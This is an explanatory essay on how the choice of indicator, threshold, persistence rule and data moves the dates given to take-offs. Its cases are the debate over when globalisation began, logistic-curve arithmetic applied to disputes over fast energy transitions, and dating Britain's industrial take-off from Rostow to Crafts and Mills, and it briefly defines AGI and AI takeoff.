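# How the criteria for onset and maturity change the dates of economic, technological and AI take-offs

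## What does it mean to date the beginning or the completion of a transition?

A take-off is the shift of an economy or a technology into fast, lasting growth. Historians apply the word to Britain's industrialisation and to the spread of electricity, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to the changes they expect from advanced AI. These shifts take years, decades or even centuries, so they have no single date. To date the beginning or completion of one, scholars have to decide what to measure, where to measure it and how much of it is enough. Careful scholars who choose differently can arrive at dates centuries apart.

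Economic historians have argued for some thirty years over when globalisation began. Flynn and Giráldez (1995), in *Born with a "Silver Spoon"*, dated the origin of global trade to the founding of Manila in 1571, because from then on all the important populated continents exchanged products continuously. Flynn and Giráldez (2002), in *Cycles of Silver*, added that ships had linked the Americas with Europe and Africa since 1492, but nothing linked the Americas with Asia across the Pacific, which covers a third of the earth's surface, until Spain had a trading port at Manila. Silver made the crossing worthwhile because it was worth twice as much in China as in the rest of the world.

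The other proposed date for the start of globalisation is the 1820s. *When did globalisation begin?* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 2002) found no evidence that the voyages of the 1490s had the effect on trade that world historians claim, and plenty of evidence for a "very big globalisation bang" more than three hundred years later. *Path dependence, time lags and the birth of globalisation* (Flynn and Giráldez, 2004) disputed this. The reply, *Once more* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 2004), explicitly rejected 1571 and the Manila galleons as the starting point. It accepted that globalisation had evolved since Columbus, but held that it became economically meaningful only at the start of the nineteenth century.

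Much of this disagreement comes from what each side measures. In *When Did Globalization Begin?*, an earlier version of their article, O'Rourke and Williamson (2000) define globalisation as the integration of international commodity markets. Without transport costs, tariffs or monopolies, a good would have the same price in two countries. Transport costs and trade barriers create a gap between the two prices, and globalisation, on this definition, is the narrowing of that gap. Trade can also grow while the gap stays the same, for instance because the importing country's population grows (England's rose two and a half times between 1450 and 1750). So they set aside the volume of trade, along with explorers and sea battles, and look for prices converging across continents.

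In *Born Again*, Flynn and Giráldez (2007) say globalisation began when all the heavily populated land masses entered into sustained interaction, directly and through one another, in a way that linked them deeply and permanently. Their evidence includes disease, crops and migration as well as trade. Old World infections killed between 50% and 70% of the indigenous population of the Americas, while maize, manioc and sweet potatoes from the Americas fed growing populations in Africa and Asia. These changes need not show up in commodity prices. In this later paper they date the beginning to the sixteenth century, without insisting on the year, and treat the nineteenth-century convergence of certain prices as a later phase, some 250 years after globalisation began.

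Each date follows fairly well from its own definition, and Flynn and Giráldez concede that a reader who rejects their definition can avoid their conclusion. De Vries (2010), in *The limits of globalization in the early modern world*, distinguished a "soft" from a "hard" definition, and later authors apply these labels to the geographical and price criteria respectively. Other definitions are also in use. Nederveen Pieterse (2017), in *Long histories of globalization*, observes that the media and many scholars start the story after the Second World War or even after the Cold War, while Andre Gunder Frank and Barry Gills, whom O'Rourke and Williamson cite, trace a single world system back at least 5,000 years.

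### The five choices behind a date

The *indicator* is the quantity whose movement dates the transition. O'Rourke and Williamson use one, the price gap, and its great merit is that another researcher can measure it again and prove them wrong. Flynn and Giráldez use several indicators and have no rule for weighing them against one another, which makes their date harder to test. But they fairly object that the price gap is only one economic series among many. They point out that living standards and productivity in different parts of the world diverged from the 1820s, in the same decades that prices converged.

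A date also depends on the *population or territory* it covers, including whose prices, which countries and which goods are counted. In O'Rourke and Williamson's account, Japan switched from virtual autarky to free trade in 1858, after American gunboats forced it to, and within fifteen years its foreign trade rose from nil to 7% of national income. By the price criterion, Japan therefore joined the world economy a generation after the 1820s. But in *The Significance of Early Globalization* (2021), de Zwart and Flynn described Japanese mines that yielded about half as much silver as all of Spanish America in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, most of it bound for China. If the criterion is links to world trade, Japan took part from the start. A single date for "the world" either averages over differences this large or, without saying so, uses one region to represent the rest.

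The *threshold* is the level or growth rate at which the event counts as having happened. Neither definition of globalisation gives a number for it. Flynn and Giráldez require that the links be deep. O'Rourke and Williamson come closer to a usable rule, requiring that trade change prices at home and that the changed prices move land, labour and capital between activities. They propose to check this in English data, where the ratio of wages to land rents should follow the ratio of land to labour while the economy is closed, and follow it less closely once world prices take over. This defines the threshold by trade's effects, but doesn't specify how weak the link between the two ratios must become.

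A *persistence rule* requires a change to last for a stated time before it counts, but a change can meet such a rule and still reverse. O'Rourke and Williamson divided the price of cloves in Amsterdam by the price in the Maluku islands, where the cloves grew. This mark-up fell from the 1590s to the 1640s, which is long enough to satisfy many rules. It then rose to a 350-year high in the 1660s and stayed high until the 1770s, under the monopoly of the Dutch East India Company. O'Rourke and Williamson reasonably discount the early fall as short-lived, but they can do so only because they know what happened in the 1660s. The criterion of lasting contact has the same problem. Chinese fleets sailed west from 1405 until the emperor stopped the voyages after 1435, and an observer in 1410 could not have distinguished them from the start of permanent contact.

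The starting point of the comparison also matters. The wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France pushed price gaps up, so a fall measured from the wartime peak can look like a take-off when it just reflects the return of peace. By the 1820s the mark-up on pepper had only returned to its early seventeenth-century level. O'Rourke and Williamson's detailed series for staple foods begin later still. Wheat cost 57.6% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, and 15.6% more in 1912. For the half-century before 1870, they admit that price data are scarcer, and they rely on tariff cuts and freight rates. They date the start of the great fall in freight rates to sometime between 1820 and 1850, which puts the 1820s at the early end of the range. Coffee and cloves do support the 1820s date, since both mark-ups fell far below their eighteenth-century levels and stayed there.

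The last element is the *data vintage*, the version of the data available when somebody fixes the date. In 2004, O'Rourke and Williamson wrote that there was very little evidence of price convergence in the three centuries after Columbus, and they invited their critics to produce more long-run prices. De Zwart and Flynn report that de Zwart has since collected such prices from the archives of the Dutch East India Company, for 16 products that made up over 90% of its trade. Between 1600 and 1800, the gap between Asian and Amsterdam prices narrowed significantly for ten of them, widened for five and showed no trend for one. Prices converged fastest for goods that the company bought in open markets, such as tea and textiles. They did not for the spices it monopolised, such as cloves, so a sample that gives cloves a heavy weight will tend to produce a late date.

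Flynn is a party to the dispute, and in 2007 he and Giráldez argued that no amount of statistical analysis could establish globalisation's birth date, so it is a little odd that statistics now support his side. The archive figures still deserve to be taken seriously, and they move the date earlier on O'Rourke and Williamson's own indicator. How much earlier depends on the threshold, since de Zwart and Flynn agree that prices converged faster in the nineteenth century. Market integration began before 1800 if any significant convergence counts, but in the nineteenth century if convergence has to be fast and reach the staple goods of ordinary households.

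### Beginnings, completions and the shapes in between

An *onset criterion* is a rule that dates the beginning of a transition, such as the year in which 1% of households own a device or the first lasting rise in growth. A *maturity criterion* dates its completion or full effect, such as 90% ownership or the point at which the share stops rising. Flynn and Giráldez apply this distinction to the dispute over globalisation, arguing that a child must be born before it can grow up and that O'Rourke and Williamson have mistaken adulthood for birth. The comparison is apt up to a point, but O'Rourke and Williamson do not regard the 1820s as globalisation's maturity. They think that earlier long-distance trade consisted mostly of luxuries for the rich and did not affect most people's economic lives, which would mean that globalisation had barely begun. That is a factual claim, so separating onset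 from maturity cannot settle it.

A level and a growth rate can also give different dates for the same series. According to estimates that de Zwart and Flynn collect, trade between Europe and Asia grew by about 1% a year from 1500 to 1800, while Western Europe's output grew by 0.4%. Over three centuries, trade therefore grew roughly twentyfold and output threefold. A
 criterion based on growth would date the take-off in trade to the sixteenth century. Yet in 1663, by a count that O'Rourke and Williamson quote, only 6% of the shipping tonnage in England's external trade was engaged with East Asia. Trade that starts from almost nothing can grow fast and still stay small for a long time, so a criterion that requires a high level gives a later date.

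Writers often date a process by an event, perhaps because events are easier to date. A stray Portuguese ship brought European firearms to Japan in 1543. By one estimate that de Zwart and Flynn repeat, Japanese workshops made 300,000 guns in the latter part of that century, more than all of Europe then possessed. The landing can be assigned to a year, but the spread of the gun can only be plotted as a curve over time, and the same is true of an invention and its adoption. Even events can be hard to date precisely. De Zwart and Flynn date the permanent link across the Pacific to "1565–1571", the years in which Spain established itself at Manila Bay.

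Such a spread often follows an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt at first, then many do in quick succession, and then growth slows because hardly anyone is left to adopt. The symmetrical version is the logistic curve. An S-curve has no corner that marks the start of the transition, so the analyst must choose a point on it.

A *structural break* is a date at which the trend of a series changes. Statisticians locate it by fitting separate trends before and after each candidate date and keeping the date at which the two together fit the data best. The fit determines the date, but the historian still chooses the series and how many breaks to allow.

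*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Authors differ on which work counts, how closely the AI must match people, and whether the system must be in use or only exist, so a date for AGI means little unless its author defines the term. *AI takeoff* is the period of rapid change that advanced AI brings, and each author defines its start and end.

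### What hangs on the date

A cause has to come before its effect, so the date of a transition limits what can have caused it and what it can have caused. If globalisation began in the sixteenth century, it could be one of the causes of the Industrial Revolution, and de Zwart and Flynn argue that it was already driving rich and poor regions apart before industry arrived. If it began in the 1820s, the order largely reverses, though the date of Britain's own take-off is also disputed. Steamships and railways, which are products of industrialisation, close the price gaps, and globalisation becomes a result. The choice of definition does not change the events themselves, such as when American silver reached China. The historian Patrick O'Brien objected that intercontinental trade came to at most 1% of British output, too little to matter much for growth. Choosing an earlier date does not answer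 this objection, which is about the size of trade.

The apparent length of a transition depends on the same choices. O'Rourke and Williamson consider the world economy of 1913 extremely well integrated even by the standards of the late twentieth century. If 1913 marks maturity, globalisation took 342 years counted from the founding of Manila in 1571, or about ninety counted from the 1820s. Anyone citing either figure as a precedent for the speed of a great transition would be wise to check that the other transitions in the comparison are dated from the same kind of onset.

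Warning time varies in the same way. On the long chronology, two and a half centuries passed between the first lasting links and the convergence of staple prices, which left ample time to notice and adjust. On the short one, O'Rourke and Williamson write that globalisation "came on in a rush". A persistence rule shortens the warning further, because an observer who requires twenty years of sustained change before declaring a take-off will declare it at least twenty years after it starts.

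## How far can the threshold alone move a date?

Suppose two historians use the same indicator, territory and data, and differ only in their threshold. One dates a technology's arrival to when it reaches a 1% share, the rule some economists use for electricity and computers, and the other to when it reaches 10%. The gap between their dates depends on how fast the share rose from 1% to 10%. If the curve has a known shape, anyone can calculate that gap and see how much of a disagreement the threshold explains.

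### Thresholds on a logistic curve

Let s(t) be the share at time t, as a fraction of its eventual ceiling. On a logistic curve,

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint, the date at which the share reaches half its ceiling, and k is the steepness. Setting s(t) equal to a threshold p and solving for t gives the date at which the curve reaches p:

t(p) = t₀ + ln(p / (1 − p)) / k

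The fraction p/(1 − p) compares those who have adopted with those who eventually will but have not yet. It is 1/9 at a 10% share and 9 at a 90% share, so those two dates lie ln(81)/k apart. This is the turnover time. Since ln(81) is about 4.39, a technology with a turnover time of 30 years has a k of about 0.146 per year, and it reaches the usual thresholds on these dates:

| Share of the ceiling | Years from the midpoint |
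|---|---|
| 1% | −31.4 |
| 2.5% | −25.0 |
| 10% | −15.0 |
| 21% (peak acceleration) | −9.0 |
| 25% | −7.5 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | +15.0 |
| 99% | +31.4 |

The 21% figure is the share at which the curve accelerates most. The share gains k·s(1 − s) a year. This gain is largest at the midpoint but rises fastest earlier, where 1 − 6s + 6s² = 0, at a share of 21.1%. An analyst who defines take-off as the point of greatest acceleration therefore dates it 22 years later than one who uses 1% on the same curve.

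A small change in the threshold moves the date most when the threshold is near 0% or 100%. Moving from 1% to 2% delays the date by 4.8 years, but moving from 50% to 51% delays it by only about a hundred days. Even moving from 45% to 55% delays it by less than three years.

All these gaps grow in proportion to the turnover time, which gives a rough test for any dispute over dates. The 1% and 10% thresholds are 0.55 turnover times apart. Two dates have been proposed for the start of globalisation, 1571 and the 1820s. The turnover time would have to exceed 450 years for the choice between 1% and 10% to explain that gap of two and a half centuries, so no plausible adjustment of the threshold would bring the two dates together.

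The threshold p is hard to apply in practice because it is a share of the ceiling, and nobody knows the ceiling until growth has stopped. If a fuel levels off at half of a country's energy supply, it reaches its midpoint at a 25% share of that supply.

### Thresholds under exponential growth

Output, unlike a share, has no obvious ceiling, and over limited periods it often grows roughly exponentially. If x(t) = x₀e^(gt), the quantity reaches level a at time ln(a/x₀)/g and level b at time ln(b/x₀)/g. Subtracting one from the other gives the delay from raising the threshold from a to b:

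delay = ln(b/a) / g

The gap between two dates depends only on the ratio of the thresholds and the growth rate. Suppose one economist sets the threshold 10% higher than another. The natural logarithm of 1.1 is 0.095, so at 0.2% growth a year their dates differ by about 48 years. If the quantity doubles every four months, they differ by about 17 days. At that rate, even a hundredfold difference in the threshold moves the date by only 27 months, compared with about 2,300 years at 0.2% a year.

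A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first, at rate k. On the 30-year curve the share initially doubles about every 4.7 years, which is why the step from 1% to 2% takes so long.

When growth is fast enough, a disagreement over the threshold hardly matters, provided both sides use the same series. Suppose one side uses the share of new cars with some device, and the other uses the share of all cars on the road that have it. The second share lags the first because old cars take time to wear out. Faster growth in the first share doesn't shorten that time, and may even make the lag look worse by comparison.

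### Ten fast energy transitions

A dispute from 2016 shows both effects. The geographer Vaclav Smil had long argued that energy transitions take decades, and that larger systems take longer to change. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, countered with ten transitions that took between one and 16 years. Nine went from 1% to 25% of their market, and the other, Ontario's closure of its coal plants, went from 25% to nothing. The quickest was Brazil's move to flex-fuel cars, which run on any mix of petrol and ethanol, and the slowest was the spread of air conditioning in the United States. The others include cleaner cookstoves in China, natural gas in the Netherlands and nuclear electricity in France. By Sovacool's count, the ten transitions affected almost a billion people.

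Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied to a journal article in which Sovacool had made the same case. They objected first to his threshold. They wrote that the historical studies he cites as evidence of slow change follow a transition to 50%, so he had halved his durations by stopping at 25%. They doubled his figures to correct for this and excluded Brazil and Kuwait for other reasons. The resulting durations were 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for Western European economies in the twentieth century.

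Doubling is too large a correction for Sovacool's cases, which start at 1%. By the formula for t(p), a logistic curve takes ln(99)/k to go from 1% to 50% and ln(33)/k to go from 1% to 25%, a ratio of only 1.31. On the 30-year curve, the two durations are 31.4 and 23.9 years. They are this close because both include the climb from 1% to 10%, which takes up most of the time. Doubling would be correct from a 10% start, because ln(9) is twice ln(3). Multiplying by 1.31 instead gives durations of about 4 to 21 years for the eight cases.

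Grubler and colleagues make a smaller error in the same passage by treating the time from 1% to 50% as identical to the time from 10% to 90%. The first is about 5% longer, since ln(99) is 4.60 and ln(81) is 4.39, but the difference hardly matters for evidence this rough.

Sovacool's own figures also suggest that raising the threshold from 25% to 50% less than doubles the time a transition takes. He gives Indonesia three years for the switch from kerosene stoves to bottled gas. In that time the number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43.3 million, enough for almost two-thirds of the country's households, so the switch passed 50% well before the six years that doubling would allow. Dutch gas took ten years to reach 25% and supplied half the country's energy by 1971, at most twelve years after the start. American air conditioning comes closest to the critics' figure. It reached 25% in 1963,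 16 years after cheap window units came on sale, and 49% by 1973. Reaching 49% therefore took about 1.6 times as long as reaching 25%, though the 1973 figure covers only single-family homes.

A large gap remains whichever factor one uses. At 32 years, even the slowest of the eight is well short of 47. The end point explains some of the difference between the two sides, but much less than Grubler and colleagues suggest, so their case must depend on their other objections.

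Sovacool takes the 25% threshold from Smil, the best-known defender of the slow view, so he did not choose it to favour his own argument. Smil applies it to whole fuels, which dates coal's arrival to 1871, when it passed a quarter of the world's energy, and oil's to 1953. Both use the same threshold for the end of a transition, so their end dates, at least, are comparable.

The logistic curve is only an approximation, and one of the ten cases departs from it badly. Nuclear power supplied 4% of French electricity in 1970, 10% in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. The first two figures imply a turnover time of about 36 years, and the last two imply one of about ten. The government had launched a large reactor programme in 1974, and the plants took some years to build. An observer in 1978 who extended the pace of the previous eight years would have expected 40% in about 1993. The formula is reliable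 for converting one threshold into another on an observed curve, but much less reliable for extending the curve into the future.

### The years before 1%

Smil measures from the first commercial production, and Sovacool from a 1% share. Coal took more than 500 years to reach 25% after the first commercial mines in England, and oil took about nine decades after the first commercial well in Pennsylvania in 1859. The logistic formula cannot convert between these two starting points, because a logistic curve never reaches zero and t(p) goes back without limit as p approaches it. The date of first commercial production has to come from the historical record.

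Sovacool uses American oil to show the difference. By Smil's count, oil took about 80 years to reach 25%, but its share rose from 2.4% to 24% between 1900 and 1925, which some historians call quick. (These are probably shares of different totals, since 80 years from the first wells is about 1940.) On a logistic curve, the rise between 1900 and 1925 corresponds to a turnover time of 43 years, not far below the range that Grubler and colleagues regard as normal for large transitions.

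Researchers call the years before a technology's main growth its *formative phase*, when firms try out designs, costs are high and few people buy. Comparing these phases requires a rule for when they end, and Bento and Wilson (2014) tested several in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*. The phase might end when a technology reaches 10% of all the units that will ever be built, or 10% of the largest size a single unit will reach. It might also end when costs fall fastest, or when the number of manufacturers drops by at least 30% from its peak and, as a persistence rule, does not climb back to 90% of that peak.

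They settled on 2.5% of potential users, the share that the sociologist Everett Rogers assigned to "innovators", the first people to adopt something new. They sensibly argue that data exist for nearly every technology in the sample and that an analyst can apply the rule while a technology is still spreading, whereas a threshold based on the eventual total can be applied only once that total is known. They also note that the 2.5% dates are close to the average of the dates given by the other rules. This is weaker support, because that average may be unreliable if the other rules are.

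*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) gives an average formative phase of 22 years for sixteen technologies under this rule. In the 2014 figures, which have the same average, the phases range from 4 years for catalytic cracking in oil refineries to 85 for stationary steam engines. Without steam engines, the average falls to about 18 years. Using the longest defensible estimate for each technology instead of the central one raises the average to 75 years. For stationary steam engines alone, the rival rules put the end of the phase between 1727, when costs fell fastest, and 1880, when the technology reached 10% of its eventual number of units. Changing the indicator therefore moves this date by 153 years, far more than any reasonable adjustment of the 2.5% threshold would.

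Grubler and colleagues cite the 22-year formative phase against Sovacool, whose cases begin after most of that phase is over. The objection is sound if his figures are read as the time from invention to widespread use, and it applies fully to his comparison with Smil. It is much weaker against the comparison with Grubler and colleagues' own figures of 47 to 69 years. Those are turnover times, measured from 10% to 90% or roughly from 1% to 50%, so they also leave out the formative phase. Adding 22 years only to Sovacool's figures would create another inconsistent comparison.

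### Whose market, and how much of the system

A better explanation for the gap is that many of the fast cases are late or small markets. Grubler and colleagues compare the spread of 13 energy technologies in the first countries to adopt them, the countries that followed, and the rest of the world, where the data allow. Technologies spread faster in regions that started later, because they arrived cheaper and already tested, but they also tended to spread less widely there. Car ownership in the United States grew throughout the twentieth century. In Japan the growth took only a few decades from the 1950s, but by the 1990s the country had only slightly more cars per head than the United States had in the 1930s.

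Combining such markets produces a slow curve even if each market changes quickly. Suppose two regions of equal size each have a turnover time of ten years, and the second reaches its midpoint 30 years after the first. The combined share reaches 10% when the first region is at 20%, and it reaches 90% 36 years later, when the second region is at 80%. A researcher would therefore be correct to report a ten-year transition for either region alone and a 36-year transition for the two combined.

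Market size alone is not enough to dismiss Sovacool's list, however. By his count, the Chinese cookstove programme reached 592 million people and the Indonesian one 216 million, together more than four-fifths of his total of a billion. In both programmes, a household could swap one stove for another without waiting for anything else to change, and the Indonesian government gave the new stoves away.

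Grubler and colleagues have good evidence that how long a change in transport took depends on whether "transport" means the engine or the whole system. In the United States, steam locomotives were replaced with a turnover time of 12 years, while the railway network took 54 years to grow and the total length of all transport routes took 80. The Soviet Union had very different politics but a similar pattern, with times of 13, 37 and 80 years.

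They add that a list of fast transitions leaves out the attempts that failed. India, for example, also ran many cookstove programmes but saw no comparable change. A collection of cases that reached 25% quickly can show that fast transitions are possible, but not how often to expect them.

### Stocks and flows

Their remaining objection concerns the indicator, which can measure either a stock or a flow. A *stock* is everything in place at a given time, such as all the cars on the road, and a *flow* is what people add or use over a period, such as the cars they buy in a year. When American regulators required catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, every new car had one in less than a year. Converters took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and twenty to reach 98%. The transition was one of the fastest on record when measured by sales, but quite an ordinary one when measured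 by the number of cars on the road.

Flex-fuel cars made up 17% of new car sales in Brazil in 2004 and 90% in 2009, and Sovacool derives his one-year transition from these figures. But Grubler and colleagues report that by 2010 only 40% of registered cars were flex-fuel, and that the Brazilian ethanol they burned supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. The transition therefore reached the same 25% threshold in about 2005 measured by sales, by 2010 measured by cars on the road, and after 2010 measured by fuel. This is the weakest of the ten cases, and the critics are right to exclude it.

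The objection does not apply to all of them. Fuel burned in a year is also a flow, but every boiler and engine in service contributes to it, so it follows the stock fairly closely. For this reason, Grubler and colleagues accept annual coal use as a measure of Europe's coal economy. By the same reasoning, the shares of gas in Dutch energy and of nuclear power in French electricity are fair indicators, so both cases remain valid.

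Even the right kind of indicator can mislead if one reads its growth instead of its share. American hydroelectric capacity tripled between 1949 and 1964, but hydropower's national share fell from 32% to 16% because other sources grew faster. Annual worldwide investment in solar panels rose sixteenfold from 2000 to 2010, but wind and solar together still supplied slightly less than 1% of the energy people used. Both examples come from Sovacool, who presents them as evidence for his opponents' view.

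He is more careful than the reply suggests. He writes that the apparent speed of a transition sometimes "has less to do with what actually happened" than with what one counts and when. Brazil's transition took one year if counted from the launch of flex-fuel cars, more than twenty from their invention, almost thirty from the start of the national ethanol programme, and more than eighty from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. French nuclear power could be dated from the experiments of 1938, the founding of the atomic energy commission in 1945 or the reactor programme of 1974. He complains that most analysts leave such choices unstated, and the dispute supports his complaint.

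Despite their tone, the critics concede that some changes have been fast. They describe how electric light took over 80% of American lighting within 25 years, while earlier changes in lighting in Britain had taken between 75 and 126 years. They also allow that extreme demand may shorten the formative phase, as the Second World War seems to have done for jet aircraft and nuclear power. It seems that single technologies can spread through large populations in a decade or so, especially when a government pays. But none of the ten cases shows a whole energy system changing that fast across the world, which is what climate policy needs and what Smil was writing about.

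Sovacool and Geels, in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, answered the critics in the same volume of the journal. They asked analysts to consider both the speed and the scale of a transition, and to give more attention to periods when falling costs or better technology speed up its spread. Nine years later, Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025), in *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions*, started from the premise that several such transitions are now accelerating. On a logistic curve, the yearly gain in share rises until the midpoint, whatever the turnover time. An accelerating transition on such a curve is therefore in its first half, but its second half could take ten years or seventy.

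## When did Britain's economic take-off begin?

Walt Rostow, the American economic historian who made "take-off" a standard term, dated Britain's to the two decades after 1783. Later scholars have proposed dates from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. Their better data explains only part of this spread. Two economists got three different dates, 1663, 1781 and 1822, from a single set of output estimates. The date depended on whether they measured total output or output per person, and on whether they were dating the first acceleration or the one that led to modern rates of growth.

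### Rostow's take-off

Rostow first defined take-off in 1952 as a rise in the volume and productivity of investment that brings a sustained increase in real income per person (quoted in *Historical growth modelling*). He expanded the idea in a 1956 article and then built a scheme of history around it, in which every society is in one of five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, or the age of high mass consumption.

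Rostow (1960), in *The Five Stages of Growth*, described take-off as several changes at once. Investment rises from perhaps 5% of national income to 10% or more. A few new industries grow very fast, and their demand for workers, services and materials makes other industries grow too. Institutions also change, so that growth becomes normal. The leading industry was cotton textiles in Britain and railways in the United States, France and Germany.

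In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) explained why take-off lasts about two decades. Earlier bursts of industry had died away, so an economy must show that it can take a shock, redirect its investment and start growing again. This is a stricter test of persistence than a count of years, because the economy must also recover from a setback. He identified the beginning of take-off by events, writing in the book's take-off chapter, reprinted in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1991), that one can usually trace it to a "particular sharp stimulus", such as a political revolution.

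Rostow's maturity criterion is technological. A society is mature when it has effectively applied the range of "(then) modern technology" to most of its resources. He offered what he called rough symbolic dates for this, and they can be set beside his take-off dates:

| Country | Take-off | Maturity | Years from the start of take-off to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | two decades after 1783 | 1850 | 67 |
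| United States | several decades before 1860 | 1900 | 60 to 70, if "several" means two or three |
| Germany | 1850–1875 | 1910 | 60 |
| Japan | 1875–1900 | 1940 | 65 |
| Russia | about 25 years before 1914 | 1950 | about 61 |

The intervals are close to sixty years. In 1959 Rostow called this an oddity, because he had derived the two sets of dates independently, and he admitted that he could not explain it. A year later he suggested that the reason might be sixty years of compound interest on the capital stock and three generations who grew up during economic growth, but he warned against being dogmatic about the exact length.

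The interval between take-off and maturity is less regular than it looks. France has the same take-off dates as the United States but matures ten years later. Rostow also changed some of his dates. In *Development*, a retrospective essay from the 1980s, he placed Germany's take-off in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, which would put its maturity 60 to 85 years after take-off began.

Another difficulty with the maturity criterion is that its threshold rises over time. Britain counted as mature by 1850 because it had applied the technology of 1850, but it would have failed the test that Russia passed a century later. Rostow also did not require a whole country to meet the criterion. He counted the United States as mature in 1900, although he dated the take-off of the American South to the 1930s, and Russia as mature in 1950, when more than 40% of its workers were still on farms.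 He acknowledged that the definition could only be approximate for a whole nation.

### The missing jump in investment

In 1960 the International Economic Association held a conference on take-off at Konstanz, and the papers came out as a book in 1963. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, objected that the defining features of each of Rostow's stages were hard to observe or to distinguish from those of neighbouring stages. He added that the available investment data did not show the jump Rostow had described.

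Rostow's own figures support the first complaint. He accepted that a country building railways might invest more than 5% of its income before take-off, as Canada did before the 1890s and Argentina before 1914. After take-off, in the drive to maturity, he expected countries to invest between 10% and 20%. A researcher who found a country investing 11% therefore could not tell from that figure alone whether its take-off was under way or already over.

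The threshold is also nearly true by definition. Suppose an economy needs £3.50 of capital for every £1 of yearly output. If it invests 5% of its income, output can grow by 1.4% a year, and if it invests 10%, output can grow by 2.9%. If the population also grows by 1.4% a year, investing 5% keeps income per person level and investing 10% raises it. On these assumptions, "investment has doubled" and "income per person has begun to rise" describe the same change, so the first cannot explain the second. Rostow had already acknowledged this in 1959, when he called the investment rule "familiar (but essentially tautological)".

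In the introduction to the conference volume, Rostow replied to the critics that a higher rate of investment is at least as much a result of earlier growth in particular industries as a cause of growth. In the later essay he blamed the misunderstanding partly on himself, for not having stressed the point enough, and partly on economists who were used to treating investment as an independent variable. Albert Fishlow, for instance, had concluded in 1965 that Rostow had two theories of take-off, one about industries and one about national totals.

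The reply makes the theory more plausible, since a booming cotton industry would produce profits for its owners to reinvest, but it removes the one number that another historian could use to check Rostow's dates. At Konstanz the economist Robert Solow had asked Rostow to specify the initial conditions and rules of behaviour that produce a take-off. Rostow answered that it required a minimum stock of transport and other public capital, and entrepreneurs who put available technology to use. He gave no figure for the minimum, so it is hard to say what evidence would have persuaded him that Britain's take-off began in 1740 or 1820.

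Rostow had another defence of 1783. He thought real income per person was a convenient but poor measure of how modern an economy was, and preferred to ask how much of the available technology it had absorbed. By that standard, slow income growth in the 1780s is not enough to rule out 1783. Most of his successors rejected this view and looked for the take-off in output, output per person or productivity.

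### Total output or output per person

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that showed a dramatic acceleration in British growth during the industrial revolution, which suited Rostow's account. In the early 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised those growth rates downwards, which implied that the industrial revolution was more gradual and that growth began earlier. Economists know the level of output in the nineteenth century better than in the eighteenth, so they work backwards from the later level. Suppose output per person stood at 100 in 1830. If it had grown by 1% a year since 1760, it would have started at about 50, but if it had grown by only 0.4% a year, it would have started at about 76. In the second case Britain would already have been fairly rich in 1760, so it must have grown richer in some earlier period.

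In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors published annual estimates of output back to 1270, for England alone before 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards. They built these up from estimates for farming, industry and services. Output per person grew by about 0.2% a year on average over the five centuries before the industrial revolution. Some later writers have taken this to mean that slow growth began in 1270 or earlier.

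An average can hide a great deal, however. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, took the same estimates, extended them to 1913 and fitted straight trends to successive periods. These are the trends for output per person:

| Period | Trend growth per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1348, and 1352 to 1663 | 0.03% |
| 1663 to 1707 | 0.84% |
| 1707 to 1822 | 0.27% |
| After 1822 | 1.03% |

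The Black Death came between the first two stretches, killing nearly half the population and leaving output per person 36% higher. These trends reproduce the average of 0.2% a year from 1270 to 1770. But in proportional terms, about a third of the total rise came in the four plague years and somewhat more than a third in the 44 years after 1663, while the centuries on either side of the plague added very little.

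A persistence rule should specify whether the level of output per person or its growth rate has to persist. The gain in output per person after the plague lasted for three hundred years, so it would satisfy any reasonable requirement that a higher level persist, but growth afterwards was no faster than before. If the rule is meant to identify lasting growth, it must require the growth rate to persist, and the first candidate in these data is then 1663.

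The take-off dates to 1822 if the test is growth at something like a modern rate, but to 1781 if the test is faster growth in total output. Crafts and Mills found that in 1781 trend growth in Britain's total output rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year, and growth in industrial output from 0.67% to 2.66%. Output per person shows no break in that year because the population was also growing fast. Output per person accelerated only after 1822. War may explain part of the delay, since Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815.

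Crafts and Mills regard the surge in industrial output as the hallmark of the industrial revolution, and they date it to 1781, two years before Rostow's 1783. Rostow favoured this kind of indicator, so his date holds up reasonably well as the start of rapid industrial expansion. It fits much less well as the start of rising income per person, which is how he had defined take-off in 1952. A more permissive criterion that counts any return to growth would move the start for total output back to 1476, which nobody calls a take-off. Output had been shrinking slowly since the Black Death, and it began to grow again mostly because the population was recovering.

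These dates are less exact than they look. For output per person, Crafts and Mills picked the break years by eye, starting from Broadberry's narrative, because the available computer procedures did not suit their kind of model. Their margins of error are narrow (e.g. 0.68% to 1.00% for the years after 1663), but they were calculated with the break years treated as known, so they leave out the uncertainty about the years themselves. In 2013, Greasley, Madsen and Wohar extended the same estimates to 2011, allowed exactly two breaks, and dated them to 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills dismiss that analysis as superficial, with some reason, since it reports no growth rates for the three periods. Even so, it shows that the dates can change greatly with a different choice of the number of breaks.

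Crafts and Mills also tried a smooth trend whose growth rate could change a little every year. Trend growth in output per person was more than one standard error above zero from 1347 to 1352, from 1662 to 1688, and from 1830 onwards. It never passed the usual threshold of two standard errors, even in the Victorian period. But year-to-year swings in output were so large compared with the trend that this method could hardly have detected a take-off, and Crafts and Mills sensibly do not conclude that Britain had none.

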